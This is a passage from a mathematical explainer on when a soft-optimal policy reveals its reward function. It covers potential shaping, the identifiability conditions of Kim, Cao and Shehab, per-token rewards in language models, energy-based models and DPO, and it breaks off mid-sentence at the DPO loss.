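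With discounting, the formula depends on whether the objective also discounts the entropy bonus. If it discounts only the rewards, the exponential form holds with the discounted return in place of $G$. If it discounts both, as in Cao and colleagues' work, the values no longer cancel. The *Primer* restores the cancellation by raising the probability of the action at step $t$ to the power $\gamma^t$. The resulting product is not a probability, but one can compute it from the policy, so the policy still determines discounted returns up to $V_0(s_0)$. The two conventions agree at $\gamma=1$.

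### The return of every trajectory, up to a constant

Taking the ratio of two trajectories' probabilities removes the last unknown:

$$G(\tau)-G(\tau')=\beta\log\frac{P(\tau)}{P(\tau')}.$$

So we can infer the difference between any two returns from behaviour. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues prove this in Theorem 1 of *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). If the dynamics are deterministic and every episode starts in the same state, two rewards produce the same soft-optimal behaviour exactly when their returns differ by the same constant on every trajectory. The paper calls this property *weak identifiability*, and the theorem holds for any horizon.

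The theorem assumes a single starting state because $V_0(s_0)$ depends on that state. With several starting states, each has its own constant, which weak trajectory equivalence allows. Counting how often episodes begin in each state doesn't help, because the environment, not the agent, determines where they begin. Shehab and colleagues use *almost-strong identifiability* for the better case, where all starting states share one constant.

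Kim and colleagues explain their theorem in terms of control. In a deterministic environment, an agent can produce any feasible trajectory at will, so the frequencies of trajectories reflect its preferences among them. As a contrast, they describe an environment in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. One special state gives a reward of $c+10$ whatever the agent does there, and all others give $c$. Because the agent's actions don't affect where it goes next, the soft-optimal policy is uniformly random, which maximises the entropy bonus. The policy would be the same if every state gave $c$. The two rewards therefore produce identical behaviour, even though the first gives a trajectory an extra 10 for each visit to the special state.

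The difference between these two rewards is still a form of potential shaping. In a random environment, the shaping term subtracts the average potential of the possible next states. If only the special state has a nonzero potential, that average is the same everywhere, so it cannot cancel the potential of the state the agent actually reaches. In a deterministic environment, the average and actual potentials are equal.

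Some work on inverse reinforcement learning has nevertheless used the exponential form in random environments, multiplying it by the transition probabilities. Kim and colleagues call this a common misconception. In their example, it would make a trajectory about 22,000 times likelier for each visit to the special state, even though the agent can do nothing to cause a visit. The *Primer* describes the error as a bias towards risk, because the formula in effect subtracts only the logarithm of a lucky outcome's improbability from its return. At $\beta=1$, a 1% chance subtracts only 4.6 units, so a shortcut that returns 10 one time in a hundred would get more weight than a safe route that returns 5. An analyst who fits this formula to a cautious person's behaviour will infer the wrong reward.

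### When the reward of each step can be recovered

Knowing every return doesn't always reveal the reward of every step. The commuter's choices determine the difference in return between the two routes, but not how much of it comes from the ride and how much from the walk. In other environments, trajectories overlap enough to separate the rewards of individual steps. *Strong identifiability* means that the data determine the reward of every state and action up to one constant.

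Suppose a mouse starts in its nest, which a tunnel connects to a chamber with food. At each of two steps, it either stays where it is or goes through the tunnel. There are four unknown rewards, one for staying and one for going in each place, and they are the same at both steps. The analyst sees the following, with $\beta=1$.

| First decision | Second decision | Share of episodes | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
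| Stay in nest | Stay in nest | 40% | 2 × nest-stay |
| Stay in nest | Leave nest | 10% | nest-stay + nest-leave |
| Leave nest | Stay with food | 40% | nest-leave + food-stay |
| Leave nest | Leave food | 10% | nest-leave + food-leave |

The first return exceeds the second by $\log 4$, or 1.39, so staying in the nest is worth 1.39 more than leaving it. Comparing the last two rows shows that staying with the food is also worth 1.39 more than leaving it. The first and third returns are equal, so staying with the food is worth 1.39 more than staying in the nest. If the reward for leaving the nest is 0, the rewards are 1.39 for staying in the nest, 2.77 for staying with the food, and 1.39 for leaving the food. The only change still possible is adding the same number to all four rewards.

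The fixed end of the episode makes this possible. Nothing follows the second decision, so it depends only on immediate rewards. The mouse stays in the nest on 80% of its second decisions there but on only 50% of its first ones, and from the difference the analyst can work out how much more it is worth to be near the food with one decision to go. The policy therefore has to depend on the number of steps left as well as on the state. Shaping with a fixed potential would change the mouse's choices here, because the mouse can finish in either chamber and the potential of the final state would stay in the return. A potential that changed from step to step could cancel that term, but the shaped reward would then usually change between steps too, which the setting rules out. Over an infinite discounted horizon, the same mouse's policy would determine the reward only up to one free number per state,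 as in any environment.

Now suppose the mouse cannot stay where it is, and a second tunnel connects the chambers. At each step it takes the left or right tunnel to the other chamber, so there are again four rewards, two in each chamber. Suppose we add 5 to both rewards in the nest and subtract 5 from both in the food chamber. The mouse alternates between chambers whatever it chooses, so the changes cancel over an even number of steps and raise every return by 5 over an odd number. The mouse therefore behaves as it did before, however long the episodes are. The analyst can learn which tunnel it prefers in each chamber, but not how the rewards in one chamber compare with those in the other.

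Kim and colleagues express the difference between these two cases with a *domain graph*, whose vertices are state-action pairs. An edge runs from $(s,a)$ to $(s',a')$ if taking $a$ in $s$ leads to $s'$. A vertex is *$t$-covering* if paths of exactly $t$ edges lead from it to every vertex in the graph, and the graph is *coverable* if some vertex at the starting state is $t$-covering for some $t$. The mouse that can stay put has a coverable graph because it can be at any of the four pairs after two edges. The mouse with two tunnels does not, because it is always in its starting chamber after an even number of edges and in the other chamber after an odd number.

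A graph is *strongly connected* if a path leads from every vertex to every other. It is *periodic* if some number greater than one divides the length of every cycle, and *aperiodic* otherwise. Kim and colleagues prove that a strongly connected graph is coverable exactly when it is aperiodic. Because the cycle lengths in an aperiodic graph share no common factor greater than one, a path between any two vertices can reach any sufficiently large length by repeating cycles. A single self-loop, an edge from a vertex to itself, makes a strongly connected graph aperiodic. A bound in *Learning in Online MDPs* (2021) implies that in a strongly connected aperiodic graph with $n$ vertices, paths of every length from $n(n-1)$ upwards join any two vertices.

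By Theorem 2 of Kim and colleagues, a weakly identifiable model with a strongly connected domain graph can be strongly identifiable only if the graph is coverable. Conversely, if the graph is coverable in $T_0$ steps, any horizon $T\ge 2T_0$ is long enough for strong identifiability. They measure the horizon in edges, so a horizon of $T$ contains $T+1$ decisions.

To see why twice the covering time suffices, take two rewards whose returns differ by the same constant on every trajectory. Let $d$ be the difference between the rewards at each vertex. Let $v_0$ be the covering vertex, and for each vertex $u$ pick a path of $T_0$ edges from $v_0$ to $u$.

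1. Start at $v_0$, return to it after $T-T_0$ edges, and then follow the path to $u$. The opening loop is the same for every $u$ and so is the total of $d$, so the sum of $d$ along the path to $u$ must be the same for every $u$.
2. Now use an opening loop that is one edge longer and stop one vertex short of $u$. By the same reasoning, the sum of $d$ along the path *without* $u$ is also the same for every $u$.
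3. Subtract the second sum from the first. What remains is $d(u)$, which is therefore the same at every vertex.

Both loops exist because a graph that is coverable in $T_0$ steps is coverable in any larger number, and $T-T_0$ is at least $T_0$.

### Tests for a particular environment

The shortest horizon that works can be far from the threshold $2T_0$. To test a particular horizon, Kim and colleagues build a *path matrix* with one row for each trajectory and one column for each state-action pair. Each entry counts how many times the trajectory uses that pair, so multiplying the matrix by the vector of rewards gives each trajectory's return. With one starting state, no discounting and no restriction on the reward, a weakly identifiable model is strongly identifiable exactly when the rank of this matrix equals the number of state-action pairs.

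For two decisions, the matrices for the mouse that can stay and the mouse with two tunnels are

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&1&1&0\\0&1&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1&0\\1&0&0&1\\0&1&1&0\\0&1&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix has rank 4, so two decisions are enough, although the covering time of 2 guarantees success only for five or more decisions. The second has rank 3 because the sum of its first and last rows equals the sum of its middle two.

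Path matrices grow quickly because the number of trajectories usually rises exponentially with the horizon. Kim and colleagues offer two tests that use only the graph. For a strongly connected graph with edge set $E$, the first uses Denardo's 1977 algorithm to find the greatest common divisor of all cycle lengths. If the result is 1, the model is strongly identifiable at some horizon; if it is larger, the model is not strongly identifiable at any horizon. The test takes $O(|E|)$ time and memory.

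The second test works on any domain graph. It raises the matrix of transition probabilities between the $|V|$ vertices to the power $|V|^2$ and checks whether the rows for the starting vertices contain any zeros. An entry is positive when a path of exactly that length exists, and $|V|^2$ steps are always enough to cover a coverable graph. With repeated squaring, the test takes $O(|V|^3\log|V|)$ time and $O(|V|^2)$ memory. If there are no zeros, every sufficiently long horizon gives strong identifiability. If there are zeros and the graph is not strongly connected, the test is inconclusive.

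Kim and colleagues suggest using such results to design experiments. For example, someone who wants to infer what a mouse values from its route through a maze should include a place where the mouse can stand still. Text generation has no equivalent, because each token produces a new state.

### Known final rewards and random transitions

Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to random transitions and to episodes that end with a known reward for the final state. They require *full access*, which means that every state is possible at the last decision, and they prove that full access at some horizon is necessary whether or not the graph is strongly connected. They derive their other condition, *full action rank*, by working backwards from the last decision, which reveals the reward up to one unknown number per state. Each sequence of actions from the start then gives a linear equation in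 those unknowns, whose coefficients are the expected discounted numbers of visits to each state. With $n$ states, full action rank means that $n$ of these equations are independent. Given full access, the reward is determined up to a constant if and only if full action rank holds.

In a deterministic, undiscounted process the coefficients are visit counts, so we can state explicitly how long a horizon is enough. Suppose every state lies within $d$ transitions of the start. If the starting state has a self-loop, $d+1$ decisions are enough. For the mouse that can stay in its nest, $d=1$, which gives the two decisions found above. If the start instead lies on two cycles whose lengths $R$ and $R'$ have no common factor, $d+RR'$ decisions are enough.

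Cao and colleagues illustrate the second case with three states. From A the agent can go to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. The cycles A–B–A and A–C–B–A have lengths 2 and 3, and $d=1$, so the formula gives a horizon of seven. But a horizon of five is enough, because the paths ABABA, ABACB and ACBAC visit A, B and C (3, 2, 0), (2, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 2) times, and these count vectors are linearly independent.

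The same horizons hold with random transitions if, in each state, the actions have as many linearly independent outcome distributions as there are possible next states. The agent then has enough control over the next state for the analyst to separate the effects of different ones. In Kim and colleagues' counterexample, all actions have the same outcome distribution, so the agent has no control over the next state.

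Checking full action rank directly takes time exponential in the horizon. Shehab and colleagues replace it with a polynomial-time test that also covers random transitions. They write the soft-optimality equations for all accessible states and steps as one linear system and compute how many dimensions of reward change leave the policy unchanged. The model is strongly identifiable exactly when that number is one. They tried the test on a five-by-five grid in which each move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise sends the agent to a random neighbouring cell or leaves it in place. With 15 steps and any single starting cell, the reward was strongly identifiable. So random environments can be identifiable too, which Kim and colleagues had left as an open question. When Shehab and colleagues removed the chance of staying in place, the reward was no longer strongly identifiable. On a grid coloured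 like a chessboard, an agent that must move lands on the opposite colour at every step, just as the mouse with two tunnels changes chambers.

### What a ranking is enough for

A perfect ranking of trajectories may not determine the best policy in a random environment, where the agent has to choose between gambles. In a deterministic environment, each sequence of actions produces one trajectory with certainty. The expected return of any policy is an average over trajectories, so it can't exceed the return of the best one. To maximize return, the agent can therefore take the top-ranked trajectory without knowing how much their returns differ.

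A soft-optimal agent's behaviour depends on more than the ranking of trajectories, because its own randomising creates a gamble even when the dynamics are deterministic. The earlier comparison of noisy and perfect judges used three trajectories with returns of 0, 1 and 10. At $\beta=1$ the soft-optimal policy chooses the middle one about 0.01% of the time. If the returns are 0, 9 and 10, the ranking is the same, but the policy chooses the middle one 27% of the time.

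A penalty for departing from the reference policy raises the same problem. If the reference policy produces the best response once in a thousand attempts, producing it every time incurs a penalty of $\beta\log 1000$, or about $6.9\beta$. Whether the improvement outweighs this penalty depends on how large the improvement is, which a ranking doesn't show.

Even without a penalty, picking the top of each ranking assumes that the agent can choose separately for every starting state. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, study language models that can't, because they cannot tell all queries apart. The paper models post-training as learning which of a model's existing strategies to apply to which queries. In its simplest example, one strategy has to serve three queries. Strategy A ranks first on two of them and last on the third, while strategy C ranks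 second on all three. If first place is worth 1, last place 0 and second place 0.9, C has the higher total, 2.7 against 2. If second place is worth 0.5 instead, the rankings stay the same but A has the higher total, 2 against 1.5.

Zhao and colleagues prove that this problem affects every pretrained model in their framework and every method that learns from rankings alone. For some objective, the trained model will fall short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies, even with unlimited, error-free rankings. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) similarly concludes that rankings of responses to the same prompt aren't enough to choose the best model from a feasible set, because they don't show how much quality on one prompt is worth giving up for quality on another. In Zhao and colleagues' framework, standard reinforcement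 learning finds the best achievable model in the limit if it has numerical scores for how good each response is, even noisy ones.

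## Apply the results to text built token by token

In the token-append process, only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the difference between any two per-token rewards is a difference of potentials. We can therefore determine exactly which changes to a per-token reward affect a soft-optimal policy.

### One path to every text

Take a prompt $x$ and any two per-token rewards, $r$ and $r'$. Let $su$ stand for the text $s$ with the token $u$ added. Starting from zero at the prompt, add up the difference between the two rewards over the tokens written so far, and call the running total $\Phi$:

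$$\Phi(x)=0,\qquad \Phi(su)=\Phi(s)+r'(s,u)-r(s,u).$$

Each text has exactly one value of $\Phi$, because there is only one path to it. Rearranging gives

$$r'(s,u)=r(s,u)+\Phi(su)-\Phi(s),$$

which is the formula for potential shaping with $\gamma=1$. The construction can fail where paths merge. If a new reward gives the commuter an extra 1 for taking the train and nothing extra for the bus, the running total at the office is 1 by one route and 0 by the other, so no single potential for the office fits both.

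Over a complete response $y$, the potentials in between cancel, and the two outcome rewards differ only by the potential at the end:

$$R'(x,y)=R(x,y)+\Phi(xy).$$

Kim and colleagues proved that soft-optimal behaviour in a deterministic environment determines every return up to a constant for the starting state. Here the starting state is the prompt and the return is the outcome reward. So $r$ and $r'$ produce the same policy exactly when $\Phi$ has the same value, the prompt constant, at every complete response to the prompt. Ordinary shaping requires this constant to be zero. $\Phi$ can take any values at unfinished responses.

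A soft-optimal policy therefore determines the outcome reward of every response up to one constant per prompt, but not how that reward is divided among the tokens. In each response, the rewards of all tokens except the last can take any values, as long as the last reward makes up the required total. For example, one grader might reward an answer about a mole as soon as the word "doctor" first appears, while another gives the same amount once the answer is finished. Training might go faster with one than with the other, but the soft-optimal policy is the same, so its answers can't reveal which grader was used. Comparisons between complete responses to the same prompt also leave the constant and the division among tokens undetermined, because Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on differences between outcome rewards.

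Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, write the soft-optimal policy over complete responses as

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Solving for the reward gives

$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

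The log ratio is observable. The last term, which depends only on the prompt, is the unknown prompt constant. Tan and Hong stress that this form follows from the objective, whatever the training algorithm. For any policy $\pi$, expected reward minus the departure penalty equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. That divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on human choices without a separate reward model, uses the same formula.

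The formula treats a whole response as one action, although a language model chooses one token at a time. Both views give the same policy. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) shows that the divergence between two distributions over responses equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so a penalty on every token adds up to a penalty on the whole response.

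### An example with two tokens

Suppose every response to some prompt consists of exactly two tokens, each $a$ or $b$. The reference policy is uniform and $\beta=1$. The trained policy chooses $a$ as the first token with probability 0.8. After $a$, it chooses either token with equal probability, and after $b$, it chooses $a$ with probability 0.9.

| Response | Probability | Reference probability | Outcome reward |
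|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.25 | log 1.6 = 0.47 |
| ab | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.25 | log 1.6 = 0.47 |
| ba | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.25 | log 0.72 = −0.33 |
| bb | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.25 | log 0.08 = −2.53 |

The last column sets the prompt constant to zero. Adding 10 to all four outcome rewards would fit equally well.

There are six token rewards, two each for the first token, the token after "a" and the token after "b". The policy supplies three numbers (0.8, 0.5 and 0.9). Three numbers remain free, the prompt constant and the potentials of the texts "a" and "b". Each row below has a prompt constant of zero and produces exactly the outcome rewards above.

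| Division of the reward | First a | First b | a after a | b after a | a after b | b after b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the second token | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | −0.33 | −2.53 |
| Mostly on the first token | 0.47 | −0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.20 |
| Penalty for starting with a | −5 | 3 | 5.47 | 5.47 | −3.33 | −5.53 |

In the last row, the immediate reward is −5 for starting with a and 3 for starting with b, yet the policy starts with a four times out of five. Both continuations of a have reward 5.47, so the soft value of the text "a" is 5.47 and the total value of starting with a is 0.47. The soft value of the text "b" is $\log\big(\tfrac12e^{-3.33}+\tfrac12e^{-5.53}\big)$, or −3.92, so the total value of starting with b is −0.92. The gap between these totals is 1.39, or $\log 4$, which gives odds of four to one in favor of a. The policy determines this gap, which combines the immediate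 reward with everything that may follow, but it doesn't determine the immediate rewards separately.

The policy does determine the gap between two final tokens that follow the same text. In every row, a is worth 2.20 more after b than a second b is. This gap equals the difference between the outcome rewards of ba and bb, because the two responses differ only in their last token.

The same count applies to real vocabularies. As in Cao and colleagues' general argument, there is one free number for each state, which here means each unfinished text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each unfinished text has 100,000 token rewards, so the policy leaves only one dimension in 100,000 undetermined. The policy still doesn't determine any individual token reward, because each one depends on the potential of the text before the token is added, the text after it is added, or both.

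The calculation also requires knowing the reference policy. Suppose the reference had chosen a as the first token 80% of the time, like the trained policy, and chosen the second token uniformly. The same behaviour would then imply outcome rewards of 0 for aa and ab, 0.59 for ba and −1.61 for bb. The response with the highest reward would be ba, even though the model writes it less than half as often as aa. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) notes that one can rewrite such a distribution relative to any suitable base distribution by changing the scores to compensate. The trained probabilities alone therefore can't show which preferences came from the reward and which were already in the reference policy.

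### Why the division stays open

The rank test described earlier confirms the count. With the six token rewards in the order of the last table, the path matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&1&0&0\\0&1&0&0&1&0\\0&1&0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Strong identifiability would require rank 6, but the matrix has only four rows, one per response, so its rank can't exceed 4. The rank is exactly 4 because each response ends with a token choice that no other response contains. The same argument applies to any prompt whose responses can be longer than one token, because there are always more token rewards than responses in that case.

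The graph is not coverable either, because once a response starts with a, no later token leads back to the prompt or across to the choices after b. Failing this test is inconclusive because a tree is not strongly connected, but the rank of the path matrix determines whether the reward is identifiable.

One of Cao and colleagues' proofs shows the role of recurrence more directly. If a process never returns to its starting state, adding a constant to every reward available there doesn't change behaviour, because the agent must take exactly one of those actions and gets the constant whichever it takes. In the example, this means adding 1 to the rewards for both first tokens and leaving the other four rewards unchanged. For a later text, such as "a", one adds the constant to the rewards for both continuations and must also subtract it from the reward for the token that led there. Every unfinished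 text allows a change of this kind.

The analyst could recover the rewards of the mouse that could stay in its nest because that mouse could face the same choice at both steps. Text built token by token gets longer at every step, so the same text never recurs, and requiring the reward function to be the same at every step adds no information.

Another common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. This is a strong restriction in environments where many actions lead to the same state, because those actions must share its reward. In a tree, each added token leads to a different text, so the assumption does not restrict the token rewards. The reward for adding b after a becomes the reward for arriving at "ab", and the six token rewards become six text rewards.

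Cao and colleagues show that in a deterministic environment, a reward that depends only on the state is identifiable up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. They call two states linked if a single state can lead to either of them, or if a chain of such links connects them. In the example, "aa" and "ab" are linked, as are "ba" and "bb", but no chain connects the two pairs because they have different predecessors. The prompt has no predecessor, so it has no links. The theorem covers discounted processes that never end, but the same method gives analogous results for finite processes in which the reward may vary from step to step.

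These results require the state to contain the whole text. Blondel and colleagues point out that if a model reads only a fixed number of recent tokens, paths merge, because different texts with the same ending become the same state. Suppose the model read only the last token, the reward depended only on that token and the next one, and all responses had the same length. Text made of a and b would then have the same structure as the mouse's two chambers, with repeating a letter corresponding to staying and switching letters to leaving. The per-token rewards would be as identifiable as the mouse's, but few qualities people want in an answer depend only on pairs of adjacent tokens.

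In Tan and Hong's model of self-correction, states can recur. A state may be a whole answer, and the model may revise answer $f$ into answer $g$ and later change it back. They assume that the reward for each revision is $h(g)-h(f)$, where $h$ measures quality. This restricts the possible rewards, because the rewards must sum to zero over any series of revisions that returns to its starting answer. The same assumption would not restrict rewards for text built token by token, because that text never returns to an earlier state and the reward accumulated so far can always serve as $h$.

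### Responses of different lengths

Adding a constant to every reward is harmless only when all episodes have the same length, as the commuter's two routes showed. In the example, adding 1 to each of the six token rewards adds 2 to every outcome reward, which changes only the prompt constant.

Real responses vary in length, so adding the same constant to every token's reward favours longer or shorter responses, depending on its sign. Suppose two responses of 10 and 20 tokens have equal outcome rewards and equal reference probabilities, with $\beta=1$. Adding 0.1 per token raises the longer response's total reward by 1 more than the shorter one's. The soft-optimal policy then picks the longer response 73% of the time, up from 50%. Subtracting 0.1 per token would favour the shorter one by the same margin. Shehab and colleagues' result that state-action equivalence implies identical soft-optimal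 policies fails here because it assumes episodes of equal length.

Adding a constant to every token's reward is harmless if the end token's reward subtracts the accumulated total. Suppose the reward for each ordinary token increases by 0.1, and the reward for the end token decreases by 0.1 for each ordinary token before it. The potential is then 0.1 times the number of tokens so far, and it returns to zero at every complete response. Padding all responses to the same length and adding the constant to the padding tokens too would also cancel the effect, but the usual convention rules this out by giving no reward after the end token.

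The central result does not require responses to have equal lengths. Kim and colleagues state their theorem for a fixed horizon, but Blondel and colleagues' proof covers responses of any length up to a maximum. A language model ends a response by generating the end token, whose probability at each point is the probability of stopping there. Forcing the end token at the maximum length is enough to make the probabilities of all complete responses sum to one. A response's outcome reward then includes any bonus or penalty for length, so a soft-optimal policy will reveal whether the reward favours long answers.

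An analyst who assumes the wrong baseline can badly misjudge how the reward depends on response length. With a plain entropy bonus and no reward, every complete response is equally likely. Long responses vastly outnumber short ones, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, all but about one response in 100,000 would have the maximum length. With a penalty for departing from a reference policy and no reward, the model reproduces the reference policy's lengths. A response's probability is a product of token probabilities, so it usually falls as the response gets longer. If training used such a penalty, but the analyst assumes a plain entropy bonus and takes $\beta\log\pi(y\mid x)$ as the outcome reward, the estimate will therefore tend to show a length penalty that the reward didn't contain.

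### Next-token models and energy models

Blondel and colleagues arrive at the same structure from probability theory. They compare two ways of defining a distribution over responses. An *autoregressive model*, the usual kind of language model, gives each possible next token a score $q(s,u)$, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. An *energy-based model* gives each complete response a single score $R(x,y)$, whose negative is the energy, and makes the response's probability proportional to $\exp R(x,y)$. Autoregressive models are easy to sample from. Energy-based models can score a response as a whole, but computing their exact probabilities requires summing over all possible responses.

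When $R$ is the sum of per-token rewards $r$, each table of rewards corresponds to exactly one table of logits. With $\beta=1$ and a plain entropy bonus,

$$q(s,u)=\begin{cases}r(s,u)&\text{if }u\text{ is the end token,}\\ r(s,u)+V_q(su)&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad V_q(s)=\log\sum_u\exp q(s,u),$$

and the two models then give every response the same probability. (A second version of the result includes a reference policy.) The paper derives the correspondence from the chain rule of probability, by repeatedly summing over the last token and then dividing. In the example, aa and ab have probabilities of 0.40 each, so the first token is a with probability 0.80, and the second token is then a with probability 0.40/0.80, or 0.5.

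The equation for $q$ is a special case of the soft Bellman equation, which relates an action's value to its reward and the value of the next state. In environments with cycles, a state's value can depend on itself, so the standard proof that the equation has exactly one solution requires $\gamma<1$, and algorithms typically have to approach the solution by iteration. In the token-append process no state recurs, so one can work backwards from the end tokens to an exact solution with $\gamma=1$. Cao and colleagues' theorem that any choice of state values fits a given policy therefore also holds for text without discounting.

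Each set of logits corresponds to exactly one reward, but many rewards fit one policy because different logits can give the same probabilities. Adding 5 to both logits after a leaves the second token's probabilities at 0.5 each. It also raises $V_q$ of the text "a" by 5, so the corresponding reward for each continuation rises by 5 and the reward for the first a falls by 5. This produces the penalty for starting with a in the last row of the earlier table. Each unfinished text has one such free number, and these numbers are the potentials described earlier. Someone with access to a model's weights can compute a single reward from its logits, but the common level of the logits in each state is not evidence about the training signal, because changing it would leave the model's behaviour, and therefore its measured performance, the same.

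Recovering an outcome reward from an optimal policy takes far less computation than finding the optimal policy from an outcome reward. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a response of $T$ tokens, computing the response's reward from the logits takes on the order of $VT$ operations. Computing the logits from the rewards takes on the order of $V^T$, because it requires summing over all continuations. With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary and 100 in the response, these are ten million and $10^{500}$ operations, so calculating the optimal policy directly is infeasible.

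The term $V_q(su)$ sums up everything that could follow the next token. Blondel and colleagues offer this as an explanation for how a model that only predicts the next token can plan ahead. They also prove that ordinary next-token training has the same minimum loss as fitting an energy-based model to the same responses. Both results assume models that can represent any function. A real network has to estimate the value of all possible continuations from the text so far, and may fail to. Its log ratios then give the outcome reward for which its actual behaviour is soft-optimal, and this reward may differ from the one used in training.

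Blondel and colleagues experimented with models small enough to check every possible response. One setting has 8 tokens and responses of length 4, which makes 4,096 sequences, and the other has 4 tokens and length 8, which makes 65,536. The networks have either 3,633 or 76,609 parameters. The energy-based models take the whole sequence as input, while the autoregressive models take only the preceding tokens. They trained both kinds of model on the same distributions, and both reached the same minimum loss, with very similar loss curves.

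They also converted the trained energy-based model's scores into logits and compared them with the autoregressive model's logits. They placed the entire outcome reward on the final token and centred the logits in each state to remove their common level. Dividing the reward differently among the tokens would have given the same centred logits. The two sets of logits converged when the target distribution had a long tail of moderately rare sequences.

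When almost all the probability was on a single sequence, the distributions still converged but the logits did not. A close approximation to the policy therefore may not give a close approximation to the reward. The paper proves that if every logit is within $\varepsilon$ of its correct value, the divergence between the two distributions is at most $2T\varepsilon$, but no such guarantee holds in the other direction. For example, two models that give a response probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion may be almost indistinguishable in their output, but at $\beta=1$ and with the same reference policy, the rewards inferred for that response differ by 6.9.

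### Without a penalty

If training includes neither an entropy bonus nor a departure penalty, an optimal policy shows only which responses are best.

With the outcome rewards from the example, every policy that starts with the token a would then be optimal, whatever its second token. An analyst who sees both aa and ab learns that they tie for the highest reward. The reward for ba could still be −0.33 or −1,000, or all four rewards could be zero. If the analyst makes the model continue from b, and its policy is optimal there too, it will add the token a. This shows that the reward for ba is at least as high as the reward for bb, but not how large the difference is.

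Small penalties come close to this. At $\beta=0.1$, with the same outcome rewards, the soft-optimal policy produces ba about once in 5,900 responses and bb about once in 20 trillion. The exact probabilities would still determine all four outcome rewards up to the prompt constant. But an analyst with only a sample of the model's responses will almost certainly never see bb, and can conclude only that bb's reward is well below the others.

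## Choose one per-token reward from the many that fit

A policy leaves one number undetermined for every unfinished text, so the many methods that report a single reward for every token must add a *normalisation*, a rule that selects one reward from the equivalence class. Some papers state the rule. In others it depends on which numbers a program reads from the model, and readers can easily mistake the result for a finding from the data.

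### Four normalisations of the same policy

In the two-token example, the trained model starts with $a$ 80% of the time. It chooses $a$ and $b$ equally often after $a$, and chooses $a$ 90% of the time after $b$. The reference policy is uniform and $\beta=1$. The simplest normalisation puts the whole outcome reward on the last token and zero on the first.

Another takes the log ratio $\beta\log\frac{\pi(u\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u\mid s)}$ as the reward for adding token $u$ to text $s$. The first a has probability 0.8, against 0.5 under the reference policy, so its reward is $\log 1.6$, or 0.47. Under soft optimality, the log ratio equals the token's advantage, $r(s,u)+V^*(su)-V^*(s)$, for every reward $r$ in the class. The log ratio is also in the class, and is the only member that gives every unfinished text a soft value of zero.

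Economists usually fix the reward of one *anchor* action in every state, for example by setting the payoff of not buying a car to zero. The policy leaves one number per state undetermined, so fixing the anchor's reward determines the other rewards. The table uses b as the anchor.

The last option is to read the model's logits as $Q$ values. Suppose the logits are 1.39 and 0 for the first token, 5 and 5 after a, and 2.20 and 0 after b, which give the right probabilities. *From r to Q* takes the reward of a token to be its logit, minus $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, minus the soft value of the text it leads to.

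| Normalisation | First a | First b | a after a | b after a | a after b | b after b | Prompt constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the last token | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | −0.33 | −2.53 | 0 |
| Log ratio | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0 |
| Anchor: b is always 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.20 | 0 | 2.53 |
| Logits as $Q$ values | −3.61 | −1.61 | 5.69 | 5.69 | 2.89 | 0.69 | 1.61 |

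The log ratios add up to 0.47 for aa and ab, to −0.92 + 0.59 = −0.33 for ba, and to −0.92 − 1.61 = −2.53 for bb. The first row gives the same totals, and so do the other two once we subtract their prompt constants. But the reward for a as the first token minus the reward for b as the first token is 0, 1.39, 3.00 and −2.00 in the four rows, respectively.

The per-token rewards also depend on the choice of anchor. If a always has reward 0 instead, the first a's reward exceeds the first b's by only 0.80. An economist may have independent reasons to think that an action has the same payoff everywhere, but there is no comparable reason to fix the reward of an ordinary word. The end token is the most natural candidate because it is available after every unfinished text. If its reward is fixed at zero, the reward of any other token is the outcome reward for stopping just after it minus the outcome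 reward for stopping just before it. This difference is easy to interpret, although most of the texts being scored break off mid-sentence.

### Direct preference optimisation

The log ratio owes its popularity to a training method. Engineers used to train on human choices in two stages, first fitting a reward model to the choices and then using reinforcement learning to maximise its score minus the departure penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, uses the fact that an outcome reward equals $\beta$ times the log ratio of its soft-optimal policy to the reference, plus the prompt term $\beta\log Z(x)$. The log-ratio part is the *implicit reward* of the policy, written here as $I_{\pi^*}(x,y)$. In the Bradley–Terry model both responses answer the same prompt, so the prompt term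 cancels and nobody has to compute it:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(I_{\pi^*}(x,y_1)-I_{\pi^*}(x,y_2)\big).$$

The preference probabilities now depend only on the policy and the reference. DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and maximises the likelihood of the observed choices. If people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

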